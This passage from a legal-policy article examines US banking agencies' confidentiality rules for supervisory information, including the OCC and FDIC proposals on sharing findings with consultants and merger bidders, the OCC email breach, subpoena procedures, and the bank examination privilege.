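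This claim is more modest than the Federal Reserve's, but it is circular. The OCC would own the bank's copy because the rule restricts disclosure, so it could hardly cite ownership to justify the restriction. It would have to rely on its authority to regulate banks. Calling the copy "property" would matter mainly against outsiders, and after *Blaszczak* the property claim is most doubtful against them. The OCC has asked the public whether it should keep a broader claim instead, such as owning all its nonpublic information until it expressly releases it.

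The OCC would also remove the warning in its current rule that unauthorised disclosure may lead to prosecution under section 641. It partly blames this warning for banks' excessive caution. It notes that only the Justice Department can prosecute under that section, and that recent cases make it unclear when the department would do so. A May 2025 executive order against "overcriminalization" in federal regulation also supported the change. If the OCC adopts it, the agency will remove the warning from its bulletins and reports of examination too.

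This would not give anyone immunity. The OCC could still refer a case to prosecutors, though it expects to do so only in "extraordinary circumstances". It would also still have to report leaks by its own employees to the Treasury or the inspector general. The authority line for the OCC's current rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (1995) also cites two criminal statutes that apply whether or not the information is property. One covers federal employees who disclose confidential business information, and the other covers bank examiners who reveal borrowers' names.

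Banks may even need to be more careful under the proposed rule, according to the law firm Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References* (2026). They would fear prosecution less but would have more recipients of CSI to keep track of. For example, the proposal would allow a bank, on certain conditions, to share CSI with a possible merger partner. If the partner used it to profit from an unrelated deal, the OCC could ask whether the bank had adequate controls over what it shared.

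### The First Amendment

The property claim also affects how the CSI rules look under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. If an examination finding belongs to the government, the rules resemble an owner's control over its own papers. If it doesn't, the rules require a company to get an official's permission before saying true things about itself, and American courts are usually hostile to such restrictions.

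No court appears to have decided whether a bank has a constitutional right to discuss its own examination. The issue came up indirectly in *United States v. Blaszczak*, where Neiman, in a brief for the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), told the Supreme Court that treating regulatory plans as property would "criminalize core First Amendment activity". The NACDL complained in a later brief that the Second Circuit's first ruling had turned the fraud and theft laws into "official-secrets acts". The Second Circuit then ruled for the defendants based on its reading of those laws, so it did not need to decide the constitutional question.

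Two Supreme Court cases suggest how a direct challenge might go. In *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Court let a judge bar a newspaper from publishing information about its opponent in a lawsuit, because the newspaper had obtained it only through the court's procedures. In *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), it struck down a Florida law that prohibited a grand jury witness from ever revealing his own testimony, because he was repeating what he had known before he testified.

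The examiners' opinions are like the information in the newspaper's case, since a bank has them only because the agency examined it. What Alder Creek already knew about its database is closer to the witness's testimony. The agencies can therefore defend restrictions on a report of examination much more easily than they could defend restrictions on a bank's own account of its problems. The Federal Reserve's exclusion for a bank's own business documents probably protects the rule from challenge more than the property claim does. Restrictions on documents that mix examiners' opinions with what the bank already knew would be the hardest to defend, and the phrase "related to" covers many such documents. To test the point, a bank would have to sue the agency that examines it, which may explain why there is no ruling.

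### Penalties for using other banks' secrets

The best-known penalties went to Goldman Sachs, which used confidential findings about other banks. In 2014 it hired Rohit Bansal, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Jason Gross, a former colleague still at the New York Fed, gave Bansal confidential documents, and Bansal shared them with others at Goldman who were advising a bank that the New York Fed supervised.

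New York State's Department of Financial Services, which regulates state-chartered banks, fined Goldman $50 million in October 2015. Goldman also agreed not to take on certain new consulting work for three years. In August 2016 the Federal Reserve fined Goldman another $36.3 million, saying that Goldman staff had used CSI in presentations to current and prospective clients to win business. The Federal Reserve began proceedings to fine Joseph Jiampietro, a former Goldman managing director, and ban him from banking.

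Bansal and Gross pleaded guilty in November 2015 to misdemeanour theft of government property under section 641, and both received probation. Prosecutors would find it much harder to bring that case under the position the Justice Department has taken since 2021. That position does not affect the Federal Reserve's fine, which the agency imposed under banking law without needing to prove a theft.

Prosecutors can also use insider trading law to punish misuse of CSI without treating the information as government property. In November 2024 Robert Brian Thompson, a former examiner and senior manager at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, pleaded guilty to insider trading and making false statements. Prosecutors said that between October 2020 and February 2024 he used confidential information to make 69 trades in seven financial institutions that the Richmond Fed supervised, for a profit of about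 $770,000. He hid his holdings on the disclosure forms he filed with the Richmond Fed.

This route has limits too. Prosecutors have to prove a trade and a breach of trust, so insider trading law would not apply to an examiner who leaked a bank's rating to embarrass it. In *Blaszczak*, the jury acquitted all four defendants of the conventional insider trading charges.

In both the Goldman and Richmond cases, confidential information got out through people at a Reserve Bank and was misused for money. Neither case involved a bank telling others about its own examination, which is what the CSI rules mostly restrict. The cases are good evidence that regulators need strict controls on their own staff and on people who leave to work for banks, but we can learn little from them about how much harm a bank would do by discussing its own findings.

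### The OCC email breach

A much larger exposure of supervisory information came from the OCC's own email system. In February 2025 the agency discovered that someone had used an administrator's account to get into its employees' mailboxes, and in April it notified Congress of a major security incident. The messages included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition that OCC staff used in examinations. Bloomberg reported that month that the hackers had been able to read about 150,000 messages in roughly 100 accounts, going back to June 2023. Rodney Hood, then acting head of the OCC, blamed long-standing organisational weaknesses at the agency.

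JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon reportedly responded by sending the OCC less information electronically. Confidentiality is supposed to encourage banks to be open with their examiners, but two of the largest banks became more guarded because the OCC had failed to keep their information confidential.

Banks then pressed the agencies to collect less. *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), from the securities industry trade association SIFMA, recommends that examiners usually look at sensitive files on a bank's own systems, by screen-sharing or in person, so that there are fewer copies to steal. It also recommends that, if a regulator takes a copy, the two sides agree in writing on where to store it, who can see it and when to destroy it.

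SIFMA goes further with the most sensitive material. It wants banks to keep in-house their detailed network diagrams and the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a bank's systems. It also argues that the harm from leaked plans for replacing executives outweighs any need examiners have to see them. The case for fewer copies is strong, but these proposals could stop examiners from seeing things they need. A penetration test provides some of the best evidence of whether a bank's security works, and a bank with a bad result has the most reason to keep the report from examiners.

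### What the agencies promised in July 2026

The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) invites banks to identify information they consider highly sensitive, such as network diagrams, detailed penetration test results and succession plans. Examiners will then discuss with the bank whether they agree and how to protect the information. The options include reading documents at the bank, viewing them directly on its systems, and accepting redacted or summarised versions. A bank that disagrees with its examiners can take the matter to more senior officials.

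In the statement, the agencies promise only to "consider a range of potential options" and examiners can still take a copy of highly sensitive data if they decide they need one for the supervisory record and their superiors approve. The Bank Policy Institute (BPI), which represents large banks, overstated the protection when it welcomed the statement for making clear that banks can keep control of such data within their own systems.

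The agencies also promised to tell banks when the agencies' own systems are breached. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026), they made this promise more than a year after the OCC notified Congress of its breach. Banks already had a similar but stricter duty to notify their regulators.

| | A bank notifying its regulator | An agency notifying a bank |
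|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 36 hours | 72 hours |
| When the clock starts | When the bank determines that a serious incident has occurred | When the agency has a reasonable basis to believe that a compromise has occurred, and has worked out which banks it affects |
| Legal form | Regulation | Joint statement |
| If the deadline passes | The regulator can take action against the bank | The bank has no enforceable right |

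When the notice period starts may matter more than how long it lasts. In the Federal Reserve's press release, *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026), the agencies promised notice within 72 hours "after discovery". Under the statement itself, the 72 hours begin only after the agency has identified the affected banks. Searching 150,000 messages to identify them could take weeks, and a bank could wait that long for notice without the agency missing its deadline.

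The promise also covers only a "material" compromise and is subject to "applicable legal considerations". The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor points out in *Federal banking agencies adopt coordinated approach to protect highly sensitive information* (2026) that the agencies do not define the second phrase. An agency might reasonably delay notice while police pursue the hackers, but the wording does not limit the exception to such cases.

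The most serious criticism is that the regulators made their promise "in a memo nobody can enforce", as Pape (2026) put it in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, which contrasted the promise with the banks' 36-hour rule. The statement itself ends with a clause denying that it gives anyone a right against the agencies or their staff. The promise is still worth something, because an agency that ignored it would face angry banks and probably questions in Congress. But a bank that missed its own deadline would face its regulator's legal powers as well as embarrassment.

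The agencies' claim to own CSI makes the imbalance worse. The copy of Alder Creek's network diagram in the Federal Reserve's files is CSI, so the Federal Reserve claims it as property, even though the bank drew the diagram and would suffer most if hackers got it. An agency that insists on owning such material should accept a binding duty to look after it. The agencies could create that duty by writing the 72-hour deadline into their confidentiality regulations, counted from when they discover a breach.

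## Sharing findings without publishing them

When a bank wants to disclose its examination findings, it usually wants to show a few pages to one outsider rather than publish them. The outsider might be an engineer it has hired to fix a weakness or another bank that may buy it. All three agencies allow some disclosure of this kind, on conditions that depend on the recipient.

### Who may see findings under the Federal Reserve's rule

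The Federal Reserve's rules are least strict about sharing CSI within the organisation. Under section 261.21 of its rule in the eCFR, a bank may show CSI to its own directors, officers and employees, and to those of its affiliates, when this is "necessary or appropriate for business purposes". Affiliates are companies under common control with the bank, including its parent. Nobody has to ask permission or sign anything. If Alder Creek, the hypothetical bank whose examiners criticised its customer database, shares that database with its parent, it can send the criticism to the parent's head of technology, but not to someone in the parent's marketing department who has no business reason to see it.

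Outside lawyers and auditors also need no special agreement to see the information their work for the bank requires. If a law firm hires a company to sort the documents, that company must promise the firm in writing to protect the information and use it only for the bank's work.

The conditions are stricter for consultants, contractors, technology suppliers and other service providers. The provider does not have to be American, but it needs a written contract with the bank, and the disclosure has to be necessary for the work. The provider must also agree in writing to follow the Federal Reserve's restrictions and to use the information only for that work. The bank keeps a written record of what it has disclosed, which the Federal Reserve can ask to see. According to the Federal Reserve Board, that record should let the bank identify the actual information each provider received.

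Alder Creek also answers to other regulators, such as its state's banking department, which may ask for board minutes that quote the Federal Reserve's examiners. Alder Creek can hand over the minutes if its contact at the Reserve Bank agrees that the department has a legitimate supervisory interest in them. The same rule applies to requests from the OCC, the FDIC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), but it covers only documents that the bank prepared for its own business. If the state wants the report of examination itself, it should ask the Federal Reserve, which can send it directly.

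Most other government bodies, including law enforcement agencies, have to apply in writing to the Federal Reserve's General Counsel for confidential supervisory information. They must explain why they cannot get it from the bank or another source, state the legal purpose they need it for, and promise not to pass it on without permission.

Under a separate regulation, 12 CFR 211.27, the Federal Reserve can give supervisory information to foreign bank supervisors if it decides that doing so is appropriate for bank supervision and would not harm US interests. Where necessary, it first gets them to agree to keep the information confidential as far as their law allows. The regulation covers only disclosure by the Federal Reserve, so if a German bank's home supervisor asks it what American examiners found at its New York branch, the bank cannot simply forward the report.

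Anyone else needs the General Counsel's permission and must show a "substantial need" that outweighs the need for confidentiality. That includes possible buyers of the bank, candidates for senior jobs, other banks and trade associations.

### What the Federal Reserve relaxed in 2020, and what it refused

Much of this freedom is recent. Before the 2020 revision, outside lawyers and auditors could read CSI only on the bank's premises, and a bank needed approval to show it to a consultant. The Federal Reserve Board first proposed keeping the approval requirement for consultants but letting the bank's contact at the Reserve Bank decide. Banks replied that this would still be slow, and one commenter suggested replacing approval with a log that examiners could inspect. The Board accepted the suggestion and dropped prior approval for service providers.

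It also loosened its draft rules for staff. The draft would have let employees see CSI only if they needed it for their "official duties", and banks worried that examiners would second-guess who needed what. The final rule uses the OCC's broader wording about business purposes.

The Federal Reserve refused several other requests. Some banks wanted to compare feedback from "horizontal reviews", in which examiners look at the same business or control function at several banks. The Federal Reserve objected that competitors could misuse market-sensitive information, and that advice written for one bank might be wrong for another. It also refused to let banks share CSI directly with foreign supervisors, because it wanted to check in each case that the supervisor needed the information.

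The most important refusal concerned mergers. A commenter argued that buyers could not plan to fix a bank's weaknesses if they were not allowed to read about them. The Federal Reserve did not dispute this, but said the question needed more thought and a consistent answer from all the agencies. Six years later, the OCC and the FDIC have proposed different answers.

### What the OCC and the FDIC would change

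The FDIC has the strictest rule in force. A bank needs approval to show the FDIC's information to almost anyone outside its staff, even its accountant. There is a limited exception for giving examination material to its parent company. The agency received about 2,900 disclosure requests between spring 2016 and spring 2026, and says it routinely approves many types of requests. An answer can take up to two weeks on average.

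The OCC's current rule is looser. Its section on disclosures by banks (OCC, 2024) lets a bank show nonpublic OCC information to its officers, directors, employees, attorneys and auditors. The bank can also show this information to a consultant who has a written contract with the bank and has signed a confidentiality agreement.

The table compares the two proposals with the Federal Reserve's current rule.

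| Recipient | Federal Reserve, in force | OCC, proposed | FDIC, proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | No approval needed | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| Service providers | Contract, confidentiality agreement and written account of disclosures | US-incorporated firms only; contract, confidentiality agreement and log; the firm accepts OCC enforcement | Contract and confidentiality agreement |
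| Executive candidates | General Counsel's permission | From the interview stage, one candidate at a time for each post, with the board's approval and a confidentiality agreement | After a job offer, with a confidentiality agreement |
| Merger counterparties | General Counsel's permission | Three for each transaction or series of transactions, with a confidentiality agreement and other conditions | Three in five years, with a confidentiality agreement and other conditions; no limit once a merger agreement is signed |
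| Trade associations | General Counsel's permission | To combine anonymised data or to lobby for members, with a confidentiality agreement; each collection lasts three months at most | No exception proposed; the FDIC asked for views |

Both agencies would rely heavily on a "qualifying confidentiality agreement", a contract in which the recipient promises to use the information only for the agreed purpose and to show it only to colleagues who need it. The agency can sue to enforce the contract even though it does not sign it. The OCC would also require notice of any violation and would require the recipient to return or destroy the information afterwards. The FDIC has asked whether it should require return or destruction too.

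The OCC's proposal is in some ways stricter than its current rule. Service providers would have to accept regulation and enforcement by the OCC as if the bank were doing the work itself. The proposed definition of a service provider includes people who perform legal and auditing services, whereas the current rule requires a written agreement only from consultants. A law firm defending a bank against the OCC may well refuse to put itself under the OCC's authority in order to read the file. The OCC has asked whether this condition is too burdensome, and it should at least exempt lawyers.

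The general test would be narrower as well. A national bank can currently share information when this is necessary or appropriate for business purposes, but under the proposed text the disclosure would have to be necessary or appropriate for "the efficacy of the supervision process". Disclosure to a consultant who is fixing a problem that examiners found would clearly meet this test, but disclosure to a candidate for chief investment officer might not. The OCC's explanation of the exception for candidates refers to business purposes, so the narrower wording may be a mistake. The FDIC's proposal uses the business purposes test throughout.

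The OCC would let a bank share CSI with a foreign affiliate but not with a foreign service provider. An affiliate may need the information to oversee the bank, and the OCC has seen no sign of the risks it once feared. It would exclude foreign service providers because it is concerned about data security and about enforcing confidentiality contracts abroad. The OCC also reasons that a bank can choose an American consultant instead, but often cannot choose its affiliates.

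The FDIC's proposal would let a bank's parent company share CSI on the same terms as the bank, and let the bank disclose it to a shareholder with more than half of its voting stock. The OCC is considering both ideas but has not proposed either. It worries that it could not check whether parent companies, which it does not supervise, were keeping proper logs and agreements. Morrison Foerster concluded that the proposals would bring the three agencies' rules closer together but leave material differences.

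### How many bidders may read the report

The OCC's current rule has no general exception that lets a bank show examination findings to a possible buyer. The proposal would create one. Proposed section 4.14(b)(1)(iv)(F) allows a disclosure if the bank has not already disclosed CSI to "three or more other potential counterparties". That wording allows three counterparties in total, though at least one law firm's memo summarised it as a maximum of two.

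Under the exception, a bank can show its report to at most three bidders, because the limit of fewer than three counts only the other bidders. Two others have seen the report when the bank approaches a third bidder, but three have seen it by the fourth, so the exception no longer applies. The OCC also describes the limit as "no more than three" in its explanation of the proposal.

How to count the three is less clear. The OCC would apply the limit to each "transaction or series of transactions". A bank talking to five possible buyers could argue that a merger with each would be a separate transaction, so the limit would never apply. The OCC can hardly intend that, and it has asked whether it should define the terms. The FDIC's limit of three possible partners in five years is easier to apply, but a bank whose first sale fell through could have no disclosures left for a second attempt two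 years later. The OCC has asked whether it should adopt the FDIC's version.

Each bidder would also have to be negotiating in good faith and use the CSI only for due diligence, the checks a buyer makes before a purchase, or other work on the deal. It must acknowledge to the OCC in writing that the examiners did not write their findings to help buyers, and give up any claim against the OCC if the findings turn out to be wrong. Finally, it must agree not to refer to the CSI in any agreement with the bank or its affiliates. The OCC added this last condition to stop buyers from making a deal depend on a better rating, which would put pressure on examiners to give one.

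The exception covers mergers between banks and a few similar deals, but not all bank sales. The OCC has asked whether to add other transactions. The FDIC's exception would apply only if the possible partner is an insured bank.

### Sharing with other federal agencies

The OCC would also let national banks share the OCC's CSI with other federal agencies unless the OCC objects in time. To share it with the Federal Reserve, a bank would send the OCC a notice and a copy of what it plans to disclose. The bank could then disclose the information if the Federal Reserve needed it for its statutory duties and the OCC did not object within 15 calendar days of acknowledging receipt.

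The FDIC would have the same 15-day period, but it would first have to request the information from the bank. It could do so only if it needed the information to deal with failing banks, set deposit insurance charges, or act as backup supervisor of banks that another agency examines.

The period would be 30 days for any other federal agency. The agency would have to make a formal or written request for the CSI and sign a nondisclosure agreement that the OCC could enforce in court. The OCC wants the extra time because such requests are rarer and the reasons for them less obvious. State agencies are not included, though the OCC has asked whether they should be.

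A bank needs its Federal Reserve contact's agreement before it discloses anything, whereas under the proposal it could go ahead if the OCC did not object within a review period. This should speed up routine requests, but the period would start only when the OCC acknowledges the bank's notice, and the proposal sets no deadline for acknowledging it. The OCC could prevent delay by starting the period on the day the notice arrives.

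When the Federal Reserve kept its approval requirement in 2020, it pointed out that no other agency let banks share that agency's information with the Federal Reserve in a similar way. The OCC's proposal would remove that complaint about the OCC, so the Federal Reserve would have less reason to require prior approval when a bank wants to share Federal Reserve information with the OCC.

### The case for sharing more

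The best argument for loosening the rules is that a bank often cannot fix a problem alone. Many small banks buy their software from financial technology companies, or "fintechs", and offer loans and accounts through them. If examiners find that a fintech's software miscalculates interest, the fintech's engineers have to correct it. Under the FDIC's current rule, the bank must apply for permission before it can show them the finding, and customers keep paying the wrong amount in the meantime.

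ICBA (2026), the trade group for community banks, welcomed the FDIC's proposal as a change it had advocated. Partnerships with fintechs can also bring cheaper loans and digital services to rural areas, according to feedback the OCC received.

The savings in paperwork would be small. The FDIC estimates that its proposal would have made at least 655 of the past decade's 2,900 requests unnecessary, about 23%, and would save all banks together at least $19,807 a year. The case for the proposal therefore depends on things the FDIC could not measure, chiefly delays and the requests that banks never made because applying was too much trouble. Avoiding these problems could easily be worth much more than the paperwork savings, since even a two-week wait matters when a bank is trying to fix a security hole.

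The argument for sharing findings in mergers is that buyers need to know what they are taking on. A buyer that has not read the examiners' criticisms may turn out to lack the money or expertise to fix the problems, which then continue under the new owner. The OCC also admits that the need for this information gives the parties a reason to get around its restrictions, so a controlled disclosure would be better than an informal one.

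Most of the proposed exceptions would do little about Bowman's concern that secrecy can shield abusive supervision, because a consultant or a buyer wants to solve the bank's problem rather than expose the examiner. The OCC's exception for nonprofit organisations is more relevant. Under it, a trade association could combine findings from many banks and show that examiners treat similar banks differently, and an academic institution could do similar research.

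### The case against

Sharing a report with more people makes a leak more likely. The FDIC expects no material increase in that risk, because it already approves most of these disclosures and because the recipients usually have close ties to the bank and an interest in protecting it. This reasoning is convincing for a bank's parent or its auditor, but much less so for a bidder that walks away from a merger and goes back to being a competitor. A confidentiality agreement can stop the bidder from passing on the report, but its managers will still know what the examiners criticized at a rival bank.

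Banks could also be forced to share CSI. At present, a bank that does not want to show its rating to a software supplier can reply that its regulator forbids it. Once the regulator permits disclosure, a supplier with enough bargaining power can make it a condition of doing business. The OCC recognises this risk and has asked whether its safeguards are sufficient. It has a similar worry about letting banks share CSI with each other, which it is also considering.

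The proposed safeguards mostly restrict what a recipient does with CSI, not how the recipient persuades a bank to share it. For service providers, the OCC would require a business need, which gives the bank some grounds to refuse. Refusal would be harder in a merger. If two of three banks for sale show their reports to a bidder, the bidder will probably assume that the third has something to hide. This would help banks with good reports and hurt those with bad ones, so disclosure could become almost compulsory in practice.

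Wider sharing could also weaken the candour that confidentiality is meant to protect. An examiner who expects a buyer to read her report may soften a criticism that could stop the deal, or exaggerate one so that nobody can accuse her of missing it. The OCC addresses this with the form in which the buyer acknowledges that the findings were not written for its benefit. The form may protect the OCC from lawsuits, but it seems unlikely to reassure the examiner.

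These objections apply much more strongly to the merger exception than to sharing with service providers. A consultant who has signed an agreement and needs to see a finding to fix the problem poses little danger, and the Federal Reserve has allowed such disclosures without prior approval since 2020. The OCC and the FDIC could reasonably adopt the service-provider part of their proposals first and test the merger exception on a smaller scale, for example by letting bidders see findings only after a bank has chosen its preferred buyer.

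### A consultant, a risk officer and four bidders

Suppose Alder Creek were a national bank and the OCC had issued a matter requiring attention about access to its customer database. The bank wants to hire a security consultancy incorporated in Ireland, appoint a new chief risk officer, and merge with one of four banks that have made offers. The consultancy, the prospective chief risk officer, and all four banks ask to read the OCC's letter.

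The consultancy is the easiest case under the current rule, which does not distinguish between American and foreign consultants. Alder Creek can send the firm the letter once the firm has a written contract and has signed the confidentiality agreement. Under the proposal, Alder Creek could not send the letter, because the firm is not incorporated in the United States. It could ask the OCC for permission, hire an American firm willing to accept the OCC's authority, or let the Irish consultants work from security tests it had run for its own purposes. In this case the proposal would delay the repair of a serious weakness.

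Alder Creek has two finalists for the job of chief risk officer. Today it can't show the letter to either of them without the OCC's permission, although whoever gets the job can read it on her first day. The proposal would let the bank show it to one finalist, with the board's approval and a signed confidentiality agreement. If she read it and hesitated, the bank would have to formally end its talks with her before showing it to the other. That limits the number of readers, but the bank could lose its first choice. If the FDIC's proposed test applied, the bank would have to make a finalist an offer before showing her the letter.

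Today, Alder Creek can't show the letter to any of the four bidders without the OCC's approval. The OCC has allowed such disclosures in certain deals involving troubled banks, but Alder Creek may not be in enough trouble to qualify. Under the proposal, it could show the letter to three bidders that met the conditions. It would need permission for the fourth, even if one of the first three had dropped out, because the limit counts everyone who has received CSI. Alder Creek should therefore wait to disclose anything until it has compared the offers and eliminated at least one bidder.

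The winning bank might want the right to withdraw if the OCC has not closed the matter before the merger takes effect. It could not put that in the contract, because the clause would refer to CSI. Instead, it could probably ask for an independent test of the database and make the merger depend on the result.

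## Answering a subpoena for examination findings

A bank can refuse to show its examination findings to a consultant or a bidder, but it has less choice once someone sues it. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery, and can subpoena people outside the case. Litigants want examination reports because they record what independent experts thought of the bank at the time and what they told its managers. If a litigant demands one, the bank's regulator forbids the bank to hand it over, but a court may punish the bank for refusing.

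### What the bank must do first

Section 261.24 of the Federal Reserve's rule in the eCFR covers this situation. A bank that receives a subpoena for CSI must:

1. promptly tell the Federal Reserve's General Counsel what the subpoena demands, with any facts that bear on whether to release it
2. tell whoever issued the subpoena about the rules, and that they must apply to the General Counsel
3. tell the court about the rules "at the appropriate time"
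4. attend when and where the subpoena requires, and "respectfully decline" to produce the information or testify about it

If the demand is an ordinary document request in a civil case, the parties go straight to the application. The OCC's current rule similarly requires national banks to notify the head of the agency's Litigation Division immediately.

The application goes to the General Counsel under section 261.23(b). Suppose a customer is suing Alder Creek, the hypothetical bank, and wants its report of examination. Her lawyer must send the complaint and any rulings in the case that bear on relevance. He must describe the information as narrowly as possible, and explain why it matters and why she can't get an equivalent elsewhere. He must also promise to obtain a protective order, a court order that limits who may see the documents. A bank that wants to use its own report in its defence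 has to apply too.

The Federal Reserve's General Counsel applies the same "substantial need" test to these requests as to those from bidders and other outsiders, and must also find that release is consistent with the Federal Reserve's supervisory policies. This section of the regulation sets no deadline for an answer. Subpoenas from grand juries, criminal courts and government agencies go to the General Counsel under a separate provision, which does not mention substantial need. Private litigants cannot get suspicious activity reports, in which banks tell the government about possible crimes, regardless of need.

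Under the rule, the customer must wait for the General Counsel's decision before she asks a court to order disclosure, a requirement lawyers call exhausting administrative remedies. She does not have to file a FOIA request, and filing one does not satisfy the requirement. Waiting gives the agency a chance to release harmless documents without a court order, and if it refuses, the judge will have its reasons. But it also lets the agency delay a lawsuit to which it may not be a party.

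### Whether the rule can stop a federal court

A judge may want the documents before the agency has agreed to release them. In 1997, a court was expecting a bank to deliver 12 years of examination reports for the judge to read privately (in camera). The OCC wrote to the court that it had directed the bank's lawyers not to deliver them, because doing so would violate federal law.

By then a federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, had rejected much of that position in *In re Bankers Trust Company* (1995). The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble was suing Bankers Trust for fraud over two derivative contracts and claiming about $195 million. The Federal Reserve had looked closely at the bank's derivatives business, and Procter & Gamble applied to it for the results without telling the bank. The Federal Reserve refused because the company had not shown a substantial need.

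Under the Federal Reserve's rule, Procter & Gamble's next step was to take legal action against the Federal Reserve, presumably in Washington. Instead it asked the judge already hearing its case to order Bankers Trust to produce the documents. The judge discussed the request with the parties by telephone, and the Federal Reserve knew about the call but did not take part. The judge then ordered the bank to give Procter & Gamble the documents the bank had prepared for the examination, and to deliver the examination reports to the court for private inspection.

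Bankers Trust argued that obeying the judge would break the Federal Reserve's rule and risk criminal penalties, while disobeying him could put the bank in contempt of court. The Federal Reserve supported the bank, arguing that the only way to obtain CSI was to apply to the agency.

The Sixth Circuit disagreed. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party demand documents in its opponent's "possession, custody or control", and Bankers Trust had the documents. The Federal Reserve claimed to own them, but the test does not depend on legal ownership. The Federal Reserve's regulation at that time also required a bank to keep refusing even after a court ordered it to disclose. The Sixth Circuit held that Congress had never authorised the Federal Reserve to direct anyone to "deliberately disobey a court order". Chief Judge Merritt added that even a statute granting that power might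 be unconstitutional, because courts cannot decide cases fairly without the information they need.

Procter & Gamble still did not get everything it wanted, because the Sixth Circuit held that the bank examination privilege exists and belongs to the Federal Reserve. The trial judge had said the privilege "doesn't exist". The Sixth Circuit vacated the order and told the judge to give the Federal Reserve notice and a chance to assert the privilege. It also left the rest of the subpoena rule in place, and thought it "advisable if not necessary" for a bank to tell the Federal Reserve about any demand for CSI.

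Not every court has agreed. In *Merchants Bank v. Vescio* (1997), the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont followed the Sixth Circuit and called the bank's trap "a false dilemma", but it rejected two earlier trial court rulings to do so. A Kansas court held in 1994 that a judge should not order production until the requester has finished the agency's procedure. A Maine court held in 1991 that examination reports in a bank's files are not in the bank's "possession, custody or control".

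The Sixth Circuit's answer is better because it gives the agency a hearing without letting it decide the outcome. The Maine court's reading is hard to reconcile with the fact that the bank itself holds the report. But a litigant outside the Sixth Circuit would be wise to apply to the agency first, since the judge may require it.

The Federal Reserve's current rule has an exception that lets a bank comply if a federal court orders disclosure after the Federal Reserve has had the opportunity to appear and object. The exception does not mention state courts, so if a state judge orders Alder Creek to produce its report, the bank must still refuse and tell the Federal Reserve. The bank has a strong reason to notify the Federal Reserve's General Counsel as soon as a demand arrives, because only the agency can authorise disclosure or argue the privilege.

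### The Fleet case

The agencies' regulations describe CSI as privileged. But *An Examination of the Bank-Examination Privilege (I)* (2022), a post on the legal blog Presnell on Privileges, explains that an agency cannot create an evidentiary privilege by announcing one. Legislatures and courts create these privileges. Courts had protected examination reports on various grounds for decades before the D.C. Circuit gave the privilege its modern form in *In re Subpoena Served Upon the Comptroller of the Currency* (1992).

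Shareholders had sued Fleet/Norstar Financial Group, a holding company that owned several banks, in a federal court in Rhode Island. They alleged that its officers had conspired to inflate the share price between September 1989 and April 1990. They said the officers knew that New England's property market was in severe decline but kept saying that Fleet was insulated from it. In early 1990, the loans and leases that Fleet reported as nonperforming, meaning that customers had fallen behind on them, more than doubled from one quarter to the next.

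The shareholders wanted the examination reports because the reports could show what the officers had known. Fleet refused to produce them, citing the confidentiality rules, and the Rhode Island court declined to compel Fleet to do so. The OCC and the Federal Reserve also refused to produce them, and the shareholders then subpoenaed both agencies and asked a federal judge in Washington to enforce the subpoenas.

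The judge ordered the agencies to hand over the reports and related communications that they had given to Fleet, along with the factual parts of examiners' notes of interviews with Fleet's staff. The judge was bothered that everyone at the bank had the reports "except the shareholders", and told the agencies they could easily avoid this by not sending such documents to the bank.

In effect, the judge treated sending the reports to Fleet as a waiver, which means giving up a privilege by sharing what it protects. This ordinarily makes sense, because someone who shows a private letter to strangers can hardly object when a court asks to see it.

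The D.C. Circuit held that this reasoning does not fit bank supervision, because examiners write their reports for the bank, so that it can answer their criticisms and explain how it will fix the problems. If sending the bank a report weakened the privilege, an agency could protect the privilege only by not telling the bank what was wrong, and the privilege would soon be "a dead letter". The court added that supervision consists mostly of this back-and-forth. In 1991, the OCC supervised about 3,800 national banks and issued only 83 cease-and-desist orders.

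The court upheld the order for the factual parts of the interview notes. It sent the dispute over the reports back to the trial judge, who had not made clear which considerations justified overriding the privilege. The judge's concern about fairness was still relevant to that dispute, because shareholders have a stronger claim to the reports if they can't get equivalent evidence elsewhere.

The Federal Reserve's rule now provides that disclosures permitted by the rule do not waive the Federal Reserve's privileges. That follows easily from the Fleet ruling when the disclosure is to a consultant who is helping to fix a problem. The OCC's proposal to let merger bidders read examination findings would be a harder case. A bidder does not need the report to answer the examiners, so a litigant could argue that the OCC had allowed the bank to share it for ordinary business reasons.

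Waiver is also a question when a bank gives examiners an email from its own lawyer. Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), the bank can show examiners the email and still withhold it from an opponent in court, as Eric Epstein, a New York lawyer, explains in *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended* (2017). The statute preserves only a privilege that the email already has, and it does not protect the examiners' opinions.

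### What the privilege does not protect

The privilege covers the agency's opinions and recommendations and the bank's responses to them, but not purely factual material. "Forty loans were more than 90 days overdue" is a fact, while "management is slow to recognise losses" is an opinion. If a document contains both, the agency should black out the opinions and release the rest. In the Vermont case, the court held that the privilege could not apply to the bank's lending manuals and its procedures for troubled loans because they were factual.

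The privilege depends less on a document's form than on its content. According to the American Bar Association's *Ten Key Points About the Bank Examination Privilege*, it can extend to letters, emails, conversations and a bank's internal messages if they reveal privileged information. CSI is defined similarly, but the privilege covers much less. A page of overdue loan figures in a report of examination is CSI, so Alder Creek may not publish it, yet the privilege will not keep it out of a lawsuit.

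The privilege belongs to the agency, so the bank can't claim it. The agency must show that the privilege applies to each document, and if it fails, a court will order production. In *Local 295/Local 851 Ibt Employer Group Pension Trust and Welfare* (2012), a case against Fifth Third Bancorp, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio quoted the D.C. Circuit on this point and concluded that the Federal Reserve had a substantial legal interest in the dispute. If the agency decides not to appear, the bank may have no privilege to rely on, however damaging the report is.

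A judge can override the privilege even for genuine opinions if there is "good cause", which usually means the need for the evidence outweighs the harm from disclosure.

### The five factors

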